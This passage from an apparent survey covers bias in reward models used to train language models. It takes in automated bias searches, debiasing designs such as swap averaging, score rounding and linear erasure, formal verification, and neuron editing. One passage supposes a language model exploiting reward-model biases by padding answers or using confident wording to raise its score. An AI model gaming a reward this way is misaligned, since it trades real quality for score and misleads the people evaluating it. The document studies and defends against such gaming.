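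In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found that length, sycophancy and overconfidence still affected the scores, though developers have known about these biases for years. They also found two problems that they describe as new, preferences for the "styles" of particular language models and sensitivity to the order of answers. A simple correction reduced some of the biases but not others.

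### Automated searches for new biases

Instead of choosing a list in advance, testers can use the reward model's own vocabulary. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) look for the individual tokens that a reward model scores highest and lowest. Because a vocabulary is finite, this kind of search can cover every one-token response to a given prompt, but not much more. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token responses, and real responses often contain hundreds of tokens.

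For longer texts, a search has to be selective. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model to suggest why a reward model scored one response above another. The explanations are in ordinary language, and no one gives the model a list of attributes to choose from. Each suggestion then goes through a test:

1. The explainer names a behaviour that is stronger in the higher-scoring response, such as confident wording.
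2. A second language model adds this behaviour to the lower-scoring response, changing as little else as possible. The score should rise.
3. It also removes the behaviour from the higher-scoring response. The score should fall.
4. Explanations that pass both tests become good examples for further training of the explainer, and an equal number of failed ones become bad examples.

Like Reber and colleagues' double rewriting, editing in both directions guards against side effects such as corrected typing errors.

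He and colleagues evaluated the explainer on 300 new response pairs. At best, 48% of its explanations passed in both directions, compared with 36% for GPT-4o and 21% for an earlier method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, about 25% would pass. The trained explainer therefore finds real influences on the score, but about half of its explanations fail the test.

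To look for biases, they applied the method to 50 response pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B. After filtering and grouping the explanations, they had six candidates:

- padding an answer with words that add little
- using formal or technical language to sound more expert
- repeating details from the user's question
- adding related topics that the user did not ask about
- using more definite or urgent wording
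- adding precise statements of uncertainty.

In an example of the last of these behaviours, the original answer predicts an accuracy of around 70%. The altered version adds that there is "roughly 80–90% confidence" in this estimate, although nothing in the question supports those numbers. Few developers would have included such a specific behaviour in a list of things to test.

The search cannot determine which preferences are faults. RM-Mistral-7B also favoured direct answers and explanations in ordered steps, which He and colleagues regard as signs of real quality. They used another language model to help select the mechanisms that seemed unrelated to quality. The preference for direct answers without unnecessary commentary seems to conflict with the preference for padding. The model could have both preferences in different contexts, but then a test of length alone would describe neither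 well.

He and colleagues next added the suspected biases to rejected responses and retrained the reward model to keep preferring the original good responses. On RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to superficial features, RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on knowing the biases. For a Skywork model, the overall result improved by one point, but accuracy on sycophantic responses fell from 79.5% to 77.1%.

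Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for errors without trying to explain them. Their method, REFORM, starts with a language model trained to write responses that people should prefer. At each step, this model proposes several likely next tokens, and the search picks one that leads to a low reward score. The finished response should be good, but the reward model underrates it. To find bad responses with high scores, they use a language model trained on reversed preferences and pick tokens that lead to a high score.

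They applied this search to 5% of the training examples and added the errors it found to the training data with correct labels. They then tested the new reward models on responses with extra length, capital letters, repetition or misspellings. The models were more robust on average, though slightly less robust to capitalisation. On unaltered responses from Anthropic's HH data, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7%, or three of the 512 test examples. Since the search did not specifically target these four changes, the improvement is further evidence that robustness can extend beyond the examples used in training.

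Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim universal robustness, and they say that generating every possible failure may be intractable. Their search also relies on the two language models to produce responses that really are good or bad. If a supposedly good response is poor, its low score is correct, and retraining on it would teach the reward model a mistake.

*BiasReducer* (2026) automates more of the process. It learns which attributes affect a reward model's score, ranks them for each new dataset and adjusts the model's last layer to reduce the influence of the relevant ones. Across five reward models, one version raised results on three benchmarks by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. The corrections can vary with the dataset, but they only target attributes that the method has already learned to recognise.

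Correcting the listed attributes can also shift the problem to other attributes. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias redirects optimisation pressure. Suppose padding an answer adds 0.5 points to its score and confident wording adds 0.4. A language model that can easily do only one of them will learn to pad its answers. If the developer removes the reward for padding, confident wording becomes the higher-scoring choice, even though it still adds only 0.4 points. The reward model would still pass a test that covers only padding.

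Even after a developer has removed a reward model's dependence on 1,000 categories, its scores must still vary with something unless they are constant. This would be harmless if they varied only with quality, but passing 1,000 tests does not show that they do. Discovering a bias lets the developer improve the reward model or its documentation, but it does not show how many other biases remain.

Failed searches can at least bound how often further searches of the same kind would succeed. Suppose a developer fixes the list and the search method, then runs 300 independent searches on random inputs, and none finds a bias outside the list. By the 3/n rule, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of further searches of this kind would find one.

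This bound depends on the method as well as the reward model. RewardExplainer can find only behaviours that a language model can describe and edit into a text. REFORM considers only tokens that are likely continuations under its language models. A small search can also easily miss rare biases. If a bias affects one response pair in 100, a random sample of 50 pairs, the number He and colleagues used, has a 61% chance of containing no example of it.

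## Guarantees that come from the model's design

Tests show how a trained reward model behaves on inputs like the tested ones. A developer can also build the model so that some kinds of dependence are impossible, or easy to measure, whatever weights training produces. Researchers have published five designs intended to do this. Their guarantees range from an exact proof to a bound that does not hold as stated.

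### Averaging over a swap

Let z be a prompt with its response, and let τ be a program that swaps the category words in both, such as "he" and "she". For any reward model r, define a new score

s(z) = ½[r(z) + r(τ(z))].

If swapping twice restores the original text, so that τ(τ(z)) = z, then

s(τ(z)) = ½[r(τ(z)) + r(τ(τ(z)))] = ½[r(τ(z)) + r(z)] = s(z).

If r gives 3.0 to a story about a male surgeon and 2.0 to the female version, s gives both the average, 2.5. This averaging guarantees counterfactual invariance for the swap, whatever the network's weights, so no test data is needed to prove it. The only drawback is that the network has to score both versions of each text.

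Demir and colleagues call this formula Reward Symmetrization and use it to calculate the credit a response gets when they train a language model. Their swap follows fixed rules that exchange demographic words and adjust the grammar.

In English, the swap can easily fail to undo itself, because "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his". If a simple word list changes "him" to "her" and "her" to "his", "The nurse thanked him" becomes "The nurse thanked her", and a second swap gives "The nurse thanked his". The averaged scores of the first two sentences then differ by half the difference between r("The nurse thanked him") and r("The nurse thanked his"). If those two values are 3.0 and 1.0, the averaged scores differ by 1.0. A program can check each text by swapping twice and comparing the result with the original. The proof covers every text that passes this check.

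The guarantee doesn't cover cues that the swap leaves unchanged. A story about Maria and the same story about Mario can still get different scores if the swap rules don't include first names. A prompt that mentions a pregnancy also reveals something about the user that no pronoun rule changes. Dialect is even harder to handle because a conversion that drops letters or merges two grammatical forms has no exact inverse.

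Averaging is also harmful where the category should matter. In the example about cancer checks, if τ changes the sex in the prompt but not the response, both responses average 0 for every patient, so the new score doesn't distinguish good advice from bad.

Another weakness, which Demir and colleagues point out, is that the averaged score can still reward responses that r scores highly for only one group, even though it is invariant. A response that scores 4 under one prompt and 0 under the other averages 2, so it ranks above a response that scores 1.5 under both. Demir and colleagues therefore developed other training objectives that compare the two groups' responses directly.

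The method extends to more than two categories if the developer averages the scores of every version of the text. Changing the category then only reorders the terms, so the average stays the same. With ten independent two-valued attributes, this takes 1,024 scores per text. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) starts from the general form of this idea, which is an integral over a whole group of transformations (a set in which every transformation has an inverse). The paper applies it to a measure of similarity between responses and treats changes of length or tone as the transformations.

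The exact integral is intractable, so Ye and colleagues approximate it with random features. Their final training objective uses measured features such as length. It adjusts the Bradley-Terry loss according to how similar the two responses' features are, and penalises the correlation between score and feature within each batch. A score can depend on a feature even when their correlation is zero, so the exact invariance of the integral doesn't carry over to the trained reward model. Shortening a text also has no inverse, because the discarded words can't be recovered.

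### Rounding the score to a few levels

If a model's output is restricted, we can calculate what the best adversary could do. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to tables of personal data. A decision tree sorts people into k cells and gives everyone in a cell the same representation, so any classifier later trained on these representations has to treat everyone in a cell alike.

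With finitely many cells, the best adversary is simple. It guesses the category in which the observed cell is more common. If p_A(i) and p_B(i) are the shares of categories A and B in cell i, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on A and on B) is

½ Σ_i max(p_A(i), p_B(i)) = ½ + ½TV.

Suppose scores can only be low, medium or high, with shares of 20%, 30% and 50% in A and 25%, 30% and 45% in B. The adversary's best balanced accuracy is ½(0.25 + 0.30 + 0.50) = 52.5%. The total variation distance is 0.05, so any yes-or-no decision based on these levels accepts the two categories at rates no more than five percentage points apart.

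The true shares are unknown, so Jovanović and colleagues bound them in three steps:

1. They use the training data to estimate how common each group is overall, with a margin for sampling error.
2. On separate data, they calculate an upper bound on each group's share of each cell. They divide the permitted risk of error among the k cells.
3. On a third set, they estimate how common the cells are and combine the results into one bound.

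The second and third steps need data that were not used to build the tree, because the tree could fit chance features of the sample it was built on. The final bound holds with 95% confidence for every classifier that uses only the cell, including ones trained to discriminate. It assumes that the data are independent samples from the population in question, but assumes nothing about the shape of its distribution.

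On a health dataset with age as the sensitive attribute, a neural network trained on one set of representations reached 79.3% accuracy, with a gap of 26.2 percentage points between the age groups' rates of positive predictions. The certificate put the largest possible gap at 39.1 points. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 more classifiers of various kinds, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Some had clearly larger gaps than the original network, but all stayed below 39.1 points. In some tests on new prediction tasks, the bound was as high as 73 points and so ruled out very little.

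For a reward model, the simplest version is to round the score. Suppose it has 16 levels, and a tester collects 50,000 random scores from each of two categories. There are 2^16 = 65,536 possible sets of levels. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, limits the error for all of these sets at once. For one category, with 97.5% confidence, no observed share is too low or too high by more than

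√((16 ln 2 + ln 40) / 100,000) = 0.012.

The errors for the two categories add up to at most 0.024, with 95% confidence overall. If the observed total variation distance is 0.010, the true distance is therefore at most about 0.034, and no adversary can exceed 51.7% balanced accuracy on the rounded score. Bounding the difference between the categories directly, instead of bounding each category separately, would lower the limit on the distance to 0.027. An observed distance of 0.010 is about what chance alone would produce if the two distributions were identical and all 16 levels were equally common.

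This provides an upper bound, which a failed adversary can't. Testing several categories raises the bound only slightly, from 0.034 to 0.037 on each distance for 19 comparisons of this size. Finer rounding raises it more. With 256 levels, the allowance for sampling error rises from 0.024 to 0.085, and with the 65,536 values of a 16-bit score it exceeds 1, so the bound becomes useless.

The certificate covers only the rounded score, so it doesn't apply if later training uses the original score. It also doesn't cover a new distribution of inputs or an adversary that sees several scores. If ten independent scores come from inputs in the same category, the distance could be as high as 1 − (1 − 0.034)^10 = 0.29, which allows a balanced accuracy of 65%. Even when the distance between distributions is small, the score can still change whenever someone changes an input's category, as in the cancer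 example.

Rounding also makes the reward model less precise. With 16 equally common levels, one in 16 random pairs of responses ties, and ties are more frequent among responses of similar quality. Where quality differs between categories, the tester can calculate the certificate separately within each quality level. Jovanović and colleagues do this for groups with the same true outcome.

### Erasing a direction before a linear head

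Many reward models end in a linear layer, or head, which computes the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. *LEACE* (2023) provides a method for removing linear information about the category from the hidden state before it reaches the head. The method changes the hidden states as little as possible while making their covariance with the category zero. For a category with two values, zero covariance is equivalent to both groups having the same average hidden state.

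If H is the original state with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the erased state is

H′ = H − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (H − μ).

Read from right to left, the formula centres the state and rescales it so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. P then picks out the component along the direction in which the two groups' averages differ. Finally, the formula undoes the rescaling of this component and subtracts it from H.

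Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, h₁ and h₂, which are already uncorrelated and each have variance 1. Their averages are 0.3 and 0.4 for texts about women, and −0.3 and −0.4 for texts about men. A head whose score is h₁ gives women's texts 0.6 points more on average than men's. The group averages differ along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and after erasure the head's score becomes 0.64h₁ − 0.48h₂. This averages 0.192 − 0.192 = 0 for women's texts and also 0 for men's. The new score has a correlation of 0.8 with the old one, so the erasure has changed more than the group averages.

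If the score is w·H′ + c and both groups have the same average H′, both have the same average score, whatever w is. Equal averages don't make the score independent of the category. In the spread example, the averages are already equal, so *LEACE* would change nothing and the score would still reveal the category completely. Even equal average scores are no longer guaranteed if there is a nonlinear layer between the erasure and the score.

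Even the equality of averages is exact only on the data used to calculate the erasure. With 10,000 texts in each group and a head fixed in advance, the remaining gap in the population would typically be about 1.4% of the score's standard deviation. But in a state with 4,096 numbers, a head that happened to point exactly along the sampling error would leave a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, note that a fully trained linear adversary must do no better than chance on the data used for the erasure. This follows mathematically from the method, so the adversary's failure there is not evidence about new data.

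He and colleagues also prove that independence overall still conflicts with independence given quality when only averages have to match. In the earlier example, 80% of responses in A and 40% in B are good. If good responses score one point higher than bad ones in both categories, the overall averages differ by 0.4 points. A score that still separates good from bad can close this gap only if responses of equal quality get different average scores in A and B.

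He and colleagues tested this on image models, not reward models. In one experiment, the permitted task was to diagnose a collapsed lung from chest X-rays, and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which is strongly associated with the diagnosis. After *LEACE*, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The erasure had seemed successful because an attack that ignored the diagnosis predicted the tube less well than the diagnosis alone would have. Their alternative erases the difference in averages separately within each diagnosis. It recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under *LEACE*, and left similar amounts of information about the tube within each diagnosis.

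If the category label is known for every input, an "oracle" version of *LEACE* predicts the hidden state linearly from the label and subtracts that prediction. For two categories, this moves each group's average to the overall average. But the correction depends on the label, so identical texts with different labels can get different scores.

### Recovering the factors that should matter

The three designs so far adjust a text, a score or a hidden state. Ng and colleagues instead try to recover the hidden variables behind a text, so that the reward model can use only Z_C, the variables statistically independent of an unwanted attribute S, such as length. But many different sets of hidden variables could explain the same data.

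Their first theorem covers the case where S is recorded for every text. It concludes that the learned variables contain exactly the same information as Z_C. Including the conditions that appear only in the proof, it assumes that:

- an invertible function turns the hidden variables into the text
- the hidden variables are continuous, and every combination of their values is possible for every value of S
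- the learned model has the right number of variables and reproduces the joint distribution of texts and S exactly
- any set of hidden values that can't be defined through Z_C alone has a different probability for at least two values of S.

Nobody can check the first two assumptions directly, because the hidden variables aren't observable. The two assumptions also can't both be true of text, because a continuous variable has uncountably many values and there are only countably many texts, so no invertible function can connect them. The theorem could at best hold approximately. A developer can test the third assumption by comparing the learned model with real data, but finite data can't establish an exact match.

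The fourth assumption fails whenever S has only two values. Some values of the unwanted variables must be more likely when S = 1, and others when S = 0. A region that is 0.01 more likely when S = 1 and another that is 0.01 more likely when S = 0 together form a set that is equally likely for both values of S, which the assumption forbids. By a theorem of Lyapunov, such a set exists for any finite number of values of S.

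A model's score can depend on S even when the variable it has learned is statistically independent of S. Let Z_C be a single variable, and let the unwanted variable Z_S be independent of it and normally distributed with the same variance around −1 when S = 0 and around +1 when S = 1. The square of Z_S then has the same distribution in both cases. A model that learns Z_C + Z_S² instead of Z_C fits the data equally well, and its learned variable is independent of S. But changing S for a single text changes Z_S and therefore the score. The penalty on dependence that Ng and colleagues add to their training would not detect this, because there is no statistical dependence.

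The second theorem needs no record of S. It relies on disagreement among human annotators and aims to recover the factors that all of them use. Its assumptions are:

- each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of hidden variables plus independent noise of a known kind
- the hidden variables vary in every direction, and so do the annotators' weights
- annotators who use the same variables weight them differently enough that no fixed linear relation holds among their weights
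- every annotator uses every legitimate factor, and no unwanted factor influences all of them.

A developer can partly check the first three assumptions. For example, n hidden variables require at least n annotators with different patterns of preference. The developer can't check the last assumption without already knowing which factors are legitimate. If every annotator prefers longer answers, the method treats length as part of quality. If one annotator ignores accuracy, the method drops accuracy from the shared factors. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by everyone would be indistinguishable from a genuine preference. The proof also requires each fitted reward to use no more variables than the true number, which nobody knows in practice.

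Both theorems protect only against the unwanted factors they define. The first counts every factor that correlates with S as unwanted, so if longer answers in the data also contain more accurate detail, the method discards the accuracy along with the length.

The experiments cover only the case where S is recorded. On artificial data with a two-valued S, the agreement between true and learned variables (R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.83. Ng and colleagues attribute the shortfall to limited data and imperfect optimisation. They then trained reward models on text in which the phrase "Yes, you are right" appeared mostly in preferred responses, and varied how often this held in the test data. Their method's worst accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 54% for the method in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. In a second test, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative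 ones mentioned size, and the worst accuracies were 60%, 31% and 34%, in the same order. Their method still showed some bias towards colour and size, averaging 0.15 on a scale where zero means none, compared with 0.42 for a reward model that used all the learned variables.

### Fairness constraints during training

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (FARO) builds fairness into the training objective. Its constraints limit the gaps between groups in the average probability that the preferred response wins. Even closing these gaps completely would only make the averages equal, which would not guarantee independence. In each of T rounds, the method retrains the reward model and then increases the penalties for any constraints the model violates, up to a maximum weight R. At the end, it averages the network weights from all rounds.

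The certificate states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every fairness gap in the population is at most

ρ + Õ(R/√T) + O(√(ln(1/δ)/n_min)).

- ρ is the error left by incomplete training within each round. More computing can reduce it, but for a neural network nobody knows the true minimum, so nobody can measure ρ directly.
- R/√T is the error left because the penalties have not settled. Four times as many rounds halve it.
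- The last term allows for sampling error, and n_min is the number of examples in the smallest group.

The symbols O and Õ hide constant factors, and Õ also hides logarithms. The paper gives no values for these and reports no numerical certificate for any model. For 95% confidence and a smallest group of 500, the last term is √(ln 20/500) = 0.077 before multiplying by its constant. That is about twice the gap of 0.037 that FARO's baseline, which has no fairness constraint, showed on census data. Reducing the term to 0.007, the gap measured with FARO, would take about 61,000 examples in the smallest group if the constant is 1. Combining attributes makes this harder, because three genders and three types of employment give nine groups, and the smallest may be tiny.

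FARO compares each group only with one reference group to save computation. If two groups are each allowed to differ from the reference by 0.02, they can differ from each other by up to 0.04, plus twice the slack in the certificate.

A more basic problem with the formula is that the bound becomes tighter as R, the maximum weight of the fairness penalties, falls. At R = 0 there are no penalties, and the method is ordinary training on human preferences. The second term is then zero, so the certificate would guarantee that any well-trained reward model is fair, given enough data. A correct bound would have to require R to be large enough for the penalties to matter. The formula also omits the tolerance that the constraints allow, although the accompanying text and a later result include it.

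The proof also relies on convexity for the claim that the averaged network is about as fair as the networks from the individual rounds, but neural networks aren't convex in their weights. For example, a tiny network that computes a·b·x from an input x will output x both when a = b = 1 and when a = b = −1. Averaging the two sets of weights gives a = b = 0, and the network then outputs 0 for every input. FARO starts each round from new random weights, which makes such mismatches likely. The proof also assumes that the gap in probabilities is never smaller than the gap in correct rankings, which is false in the example where both groups average 0.6.

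The experiments are therefore better evidence for FARO than its certificate is. On the census data, the version that targets equalized odds reduced the gap in equalized odds from 0.112 to 0.073, and the version that targets "counterfactual fairness" reduced the gap in that measure from 0.062 to 0.042. The first improvement is uncertain, because the baseline's standard deviation was 0.132. Accuracy was 87.7% for the baseline and between 88.4% and 88.9% for the three versions of FARO.

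For language, the researchers trained reward models on PRISM and used them to choose answers in BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Some questions don't give enough information to answer, so the correct choice is that nobody can tell. On these, the bias score of Gemma-2-2B fell from 14.7 to 6.8 with the parity constraint, while accuracy fell from 63.9% to 63.2%. Phi-3-Mini's bias fell from 11.9 to 9.2, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B's from 11.4 to 9.1. The baselines are the original language models rather than reward models trained on PRISM without constraints, so part of the improvement may come from the preference data.

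In another test, the reward model picked one of ten answers to sentences that mention a person's identity, and a separate classifier rated the toxicity of the chosen answer. For Gemma, the ratio of this toxicity to that of an answer not selected this way was 0.71 in the baseline and 0.19 with the equalized-odds constraint. The best versions for the other two models lowered the ratio much less, from 1.01 to 0.93 and from 0.95 to 0.91.

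### The five designs compared

| Design | What it guarantees | Where the guarantee holds | What it assumes | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over a swap | Exactly the same score before and after the swap | Every text that a double swap restores | The swap captures the change of category | First names, dialect and other indirect cues |
| Rounding to a few levels | An upper bound on every adversary's accuracy, with stated confidence | The sampled distribution | Random samples, correct labels, levels fixed in advance | The unrounded score, new distributions, effects on individual inputs |
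| Linear erasure before a linear head | Equal average scores | The data used to calculate the erasure | Nothing nonlinear between erasure and score | Differences in spread, new data, differences at equal quality |
| Recovering legitimate factors | No response to the unwanted attribute | Texts from the assumed process | Conditions on hidden variables that are mostly uncheckable and partly false for text | Attributes not in the model, biases that all annotators share |
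| Fairness constraints in training | Small gaps in average preference probability, but the proof fails | The training distribution | Convexity and a large enough penalty | Differences in spread, and even the averages without a separate test |

A developer can combine the first two designs by rounding the averaged score. The rounded score is still exactly invariant to the swap, because equal scores round to the same level. With a random sample of rounded scores labelled by category, the developer can then bound how much information the scores carry about the category through everything the swap doesn't change, including first names and dialect.

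## Proofs and evidence from inside the trained network

Most existing reward models use none of the designs in the previous section, but anyone who has a trained network's weights can analyse the network itself instead of sampling its outputs. Formal verification uses the weights to prove a property for every input in a stated set. Interpretability research uses them to find out which parts of a network produce a behaviour. Its evidence is weaker than a proof, but it works on much larger models.

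### Two copies of one network

A verification problem consists of a trained network, a set of permitted inputs and a condition on the output. The verifier is a program that tries to prove that the output meets the condition for every permitted input. If it finds an input whose output doesn't, it returns that input as a counterexample. It can also run out of time without an answer.

Independence from a category involves two outputs, so the tester places two copies of the network side by side. Both have the same weights and receive the same input except for the category, and the verifier bounds the gap between their scores. For the one-neuron example, r(x, c) = x + ReLU(50x + c − 50), the gap is

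D(x) = r(x, 1) − r(x, 0) = ReLU(50x − 49) − ReLU(50x − 50).

The second ReLU is zero for every x between 0 and 1, because 50x − 50 is never positive there. The input to the first ReLU runs from −49 to 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. The category can therefore change the score by at most 1. If x is at most 0.98, the first ReLU is also zero, and the category does not change the score.

These few lines cover infinitely many inputs, whereas 100 random tests had a 13% chance of missing the dependence. Given the claim that the gap never exceeds 0.5, a verifier could return the counterexample x = 0.995, where the gap is 0.75.

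The method proves counterfactual invariance within a tolerance, not statistical independence.

### Interval bounds and branching

Verifiers automate this calculation by passing ranges of numbers through the network. If x lies between 0 and 1, then 50x − 49 lies between −49 and 1, and its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. Each step may make the range wider than necessary, but it never excludes a possible value, so the final range is a valid bound.

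The ranges can become very loose. If a verifier handles the two copies separately, it bounds the score between 0 and 2 for c = 1 and between 0 and 1 for c = 0. Subtracting these ranges puts the gap between −1 and 2, although it really lies between 0 and 1. The range is too wide because it allows for x = 1 in one copy and x = 0 in the other, when x is the same in both. Better methods track how each quantity depends on the input, which lets the shared x cancel.

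Verifiers can also tighten a bound by branching, or splitting the problem into cases. With separate ranges, pieces of width 0.01 limit the gap to 0.01 in either direction, so 98 pieces cover the inputs from 0 to 0.98. But splitting ten inputs this finely would produce about 8 × 10^19 pieces.

A verifier can also consider separately the cases where a neuron is on and where it is off. In the example, if the neuron in the c = 1 copy is off, the gap is 0. If it is on, x is at least 0.98 and the gap is 50x − 49, which is at most 1. These two cases give the exact answer. A network with 300 undecided neurons could have 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. Verifiers can often settle many of these cases with a single bound, but not always.

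Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method solves every problem of this kind without the running time growing explosively in the worst case. A small construction shows why the difficulty also applies to category-independence. Take a logical formula made of m clauses, such as "A or not B or C", where each letter is an input that can be 0 or 1. The expression

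1 − ReLU(1 − A − (1 − B) − C)

is 1 if this clause is true and 0 if it is false. Let S be the number of true clauses, and add ReLU(S − m + c) to the score. When c = 0, this term is always zero. When c = 1, it is 1 if all the clauses are true and 0 otherwise. The category therefore affects the score for some input exactly when some choice of inputs makes the whole formula true. Deciding whether such a choice exists is a famous NP-complete problem, so a verifier that could quickly check every network for dependence on c could also solve that problem quickly.

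This result doesn't show that any particular reward model is hard to verify, because reward models are not trained to encode logic puzzles. The sizes of the networks that verifiers work on are better evidence of how hard verification is in practice.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

Researchers compare their tools at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets none if it runs out of time, and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

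The table lists some of the competition's networks alongside three reward models, whose sizes come from *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026).

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP, a sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu, for aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT, small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
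| cGAN, image generators, some with a transformer | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 |
| GRM, a reward model | 2 billion | a whole text |
| FsfairX, a reward model | 7 billion | a whole text |
| INF-ORM, a reward model | 70 billion | a whole text |

Reward models are transformers, which are harder to verify than simple ReLU networks because they multiply activations by one another and use more complicated functions. The two networks in the ViT benchmark therefore have only two or three layers and replace a standard normalisation step with a simpler one. The verifier also only has to consider changes of at most 1/255 of the brightness range per pixel. The reward model FsfairX has about 92,000 times as many parameters as the larger of the two networks.

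A network's parameter count is only a rough guide to how hard it is to verify. The cGAN networks are much larger, but only five input numbers vary, and some of the VGG16 problems change a single pixel. The tools also may not solve every problem about a network in the competition.

These sizes were the same in the previous year's report by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The software may improve faster than the unchanged sizes suggest. The tool that came second in 2026, vibecheck, took its developers two months to build with Claude Code, mostly using the language model Opus 4.8.

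Since 2026, the competition's standard format has also supported properties that involve several applications of the same network. Ladner and colleagues list a new benchmark for monotonicity on the small ACAS Xu networks. Monotonicity means that a larger input gives a larger output, so, like category-independence, it involves comparing two runs of one network.

One entrant in the competition, SobolBox, samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs, and sometimes reports on that basis that a property holds. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". They rest on finite testing, not proof, which matters for anyone who wants to call a reward model "verified".

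A proof also has to allow for rounding. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round at each step, and the organisers acknowledge that borderline results can depend on how the software runs the network. Reward models often use 16-bit numbers. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values between 2 and 4 are 1/64 apart, so two scores that are equal in exact arithmetic could differ by 1/64 or more in practice.

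### Stating the property for text

A verifier that could handle 70 billion parameters would still need an exact description of the inputs to compare. This is easy to give for tables of personal data, because the category is a column. Biswas and Rajan's *Fairify* (2023) verifies networks that take such data by searching for two people who differ only in a protected attribute but get different decisions. To keep the search manageable, it splits the possible inputs into regions and removes neurons that stay inactive within a region. The latest version of NNV, one of the competition's tools, can also check fairness.

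A reward model takes a sequence of tokens as input, with no separate input for the category. One solution is to restrict the claim to a finite list of texts. If a tester scores both versions of all 240 Winogender pairs, the result is a complete proof about those pairs on that software and hardware. A template with ten gaps and 20 possible words for each gives about 10^13 texts, which would take more than 300 years to test at 1,000 pairs a second. A verifier could be useful for such a set, which is exactly defined but too large to test in full.

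Another approach, taken from work on images, allows small changes to the numbers that represent each token. This gives the verifier a well-defined set of inputs to check, but most of them don't correspond to any text. The set would also leave out most changes of category. For example, a sentence rewritten in another dialect may have more or fewer tokens, so it isn't a small numerical change to the original.

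A tester could instead define the category through a second network, such as a dialect classifier, and ask for a proof about every text that the classifier assigns to a dialect. Similarly, in the cGAN benchmark, one network draws a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance, a second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks that the estimate is close to the request. A proof establishes that the two networks agree, even if a person could not recognise the image. With a dialect classifier, the verifier could likewise return a meaningless string as a counterexample because the classifier labels it as African American Language.

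Scale and specification are therefore separate obstacles to verification. Swapping "he" and "she" is easy to specify, so the main obstacle for an ordinary reward model is scale. Averaging over the swap avoids this obstacle, because its proof doesn't depend on the weights. For a dialect or a type of harm, even a network with 4,000 parameters couldn't be verified in the intended sense, because nobody has a formal rule that picks out exactly the right texts.

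### Finding and changing neurons

Interpretability methods already work on reward models with billions of parameters. The simplest is the probe, a small model trained to predict a category from the network's internal activations. A probe is in effect an adversary trained on a hidden state, so like any adversary it can miss information about the category that is present. Even when a probe succeeds, the reward model may not use that information to compute the score.

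Researchers can learn more by changing the activations and observing the score. Shinoda and colleagues did this for five features of a response: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks, and bold text. They ran 500 examples through each reward model and measured how strongly each neuron's activation correlated with each feature. They then fixed the most strongly correlated neurons at their median values, so they could no longer vary with the response.

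The edit changed 21,500 neurons in GRM, or 1.7% of the total, and 1,900 in FsfairX, or 0.085%. To test the edit, the researchers used the edited models to choose the best and worst of several responses to the same prompt. They then counted how often the chosen response had more of each feature than the rejected one.

| Feature | GRM before | GRM after | FsfairX before | FsfairX after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
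| Length | 54.9% | 51.7% | 63.2% | 63.4% |
| Paragraphs | 55.9% | 52.1% | 57.4% | 57.8% |
| Overlap with prompt | 55.5% | 56.0% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| Exclamation marks | 67.6% | 61.9% | 52.0% | 53.0% |
| Bold text | 65.3% | 65.0% | 67.1% | 68.3% |

After the edit, GRM's preferences for longer answers, more paragraphs and exclamation marks weakened. FsfairX hardly changed, and four of its five rates rose slightly. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that FsfairX changed so little because the edit affected fewer of its neurons. The edited models were still useful for choosing training data, since language models trained on their choices scored about as well on two tests as those trained with the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM.

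The paper's opening example shows how small the effects on a score can be. FsfairX gave −3.0312 to a false but well-formatted answer about autumn leaves and −3.0468 to a correct, plainly written one. The gap is one step in bfloat16. After the edit, the correct answer scored higher, at −3.0625 against −3.1250, but the predicted preference for it was only 52%.

Shinoda and colleagues explain the method with a causal diagram in which the response affects the score both through the selected neurons and directly. Fixing the neurons blocks the first path, so the edited model's preferences depend only on the second, which can carry the same bias. For example, if two neurons both encode length and each contributes half of length's effect on the score, fixing one leaves the other half in place.

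The selection can also miss a strong signal spread over many neurons. Suppose 10,000 neurons each have a correlation of 0.1 with length, and the rest of their activity is independent noise. None of them would stand out in a search for strong correlations, but their sum has a correlation of 0.995 with length, because the noise largely averages out. A later layer can easily compute this sum.

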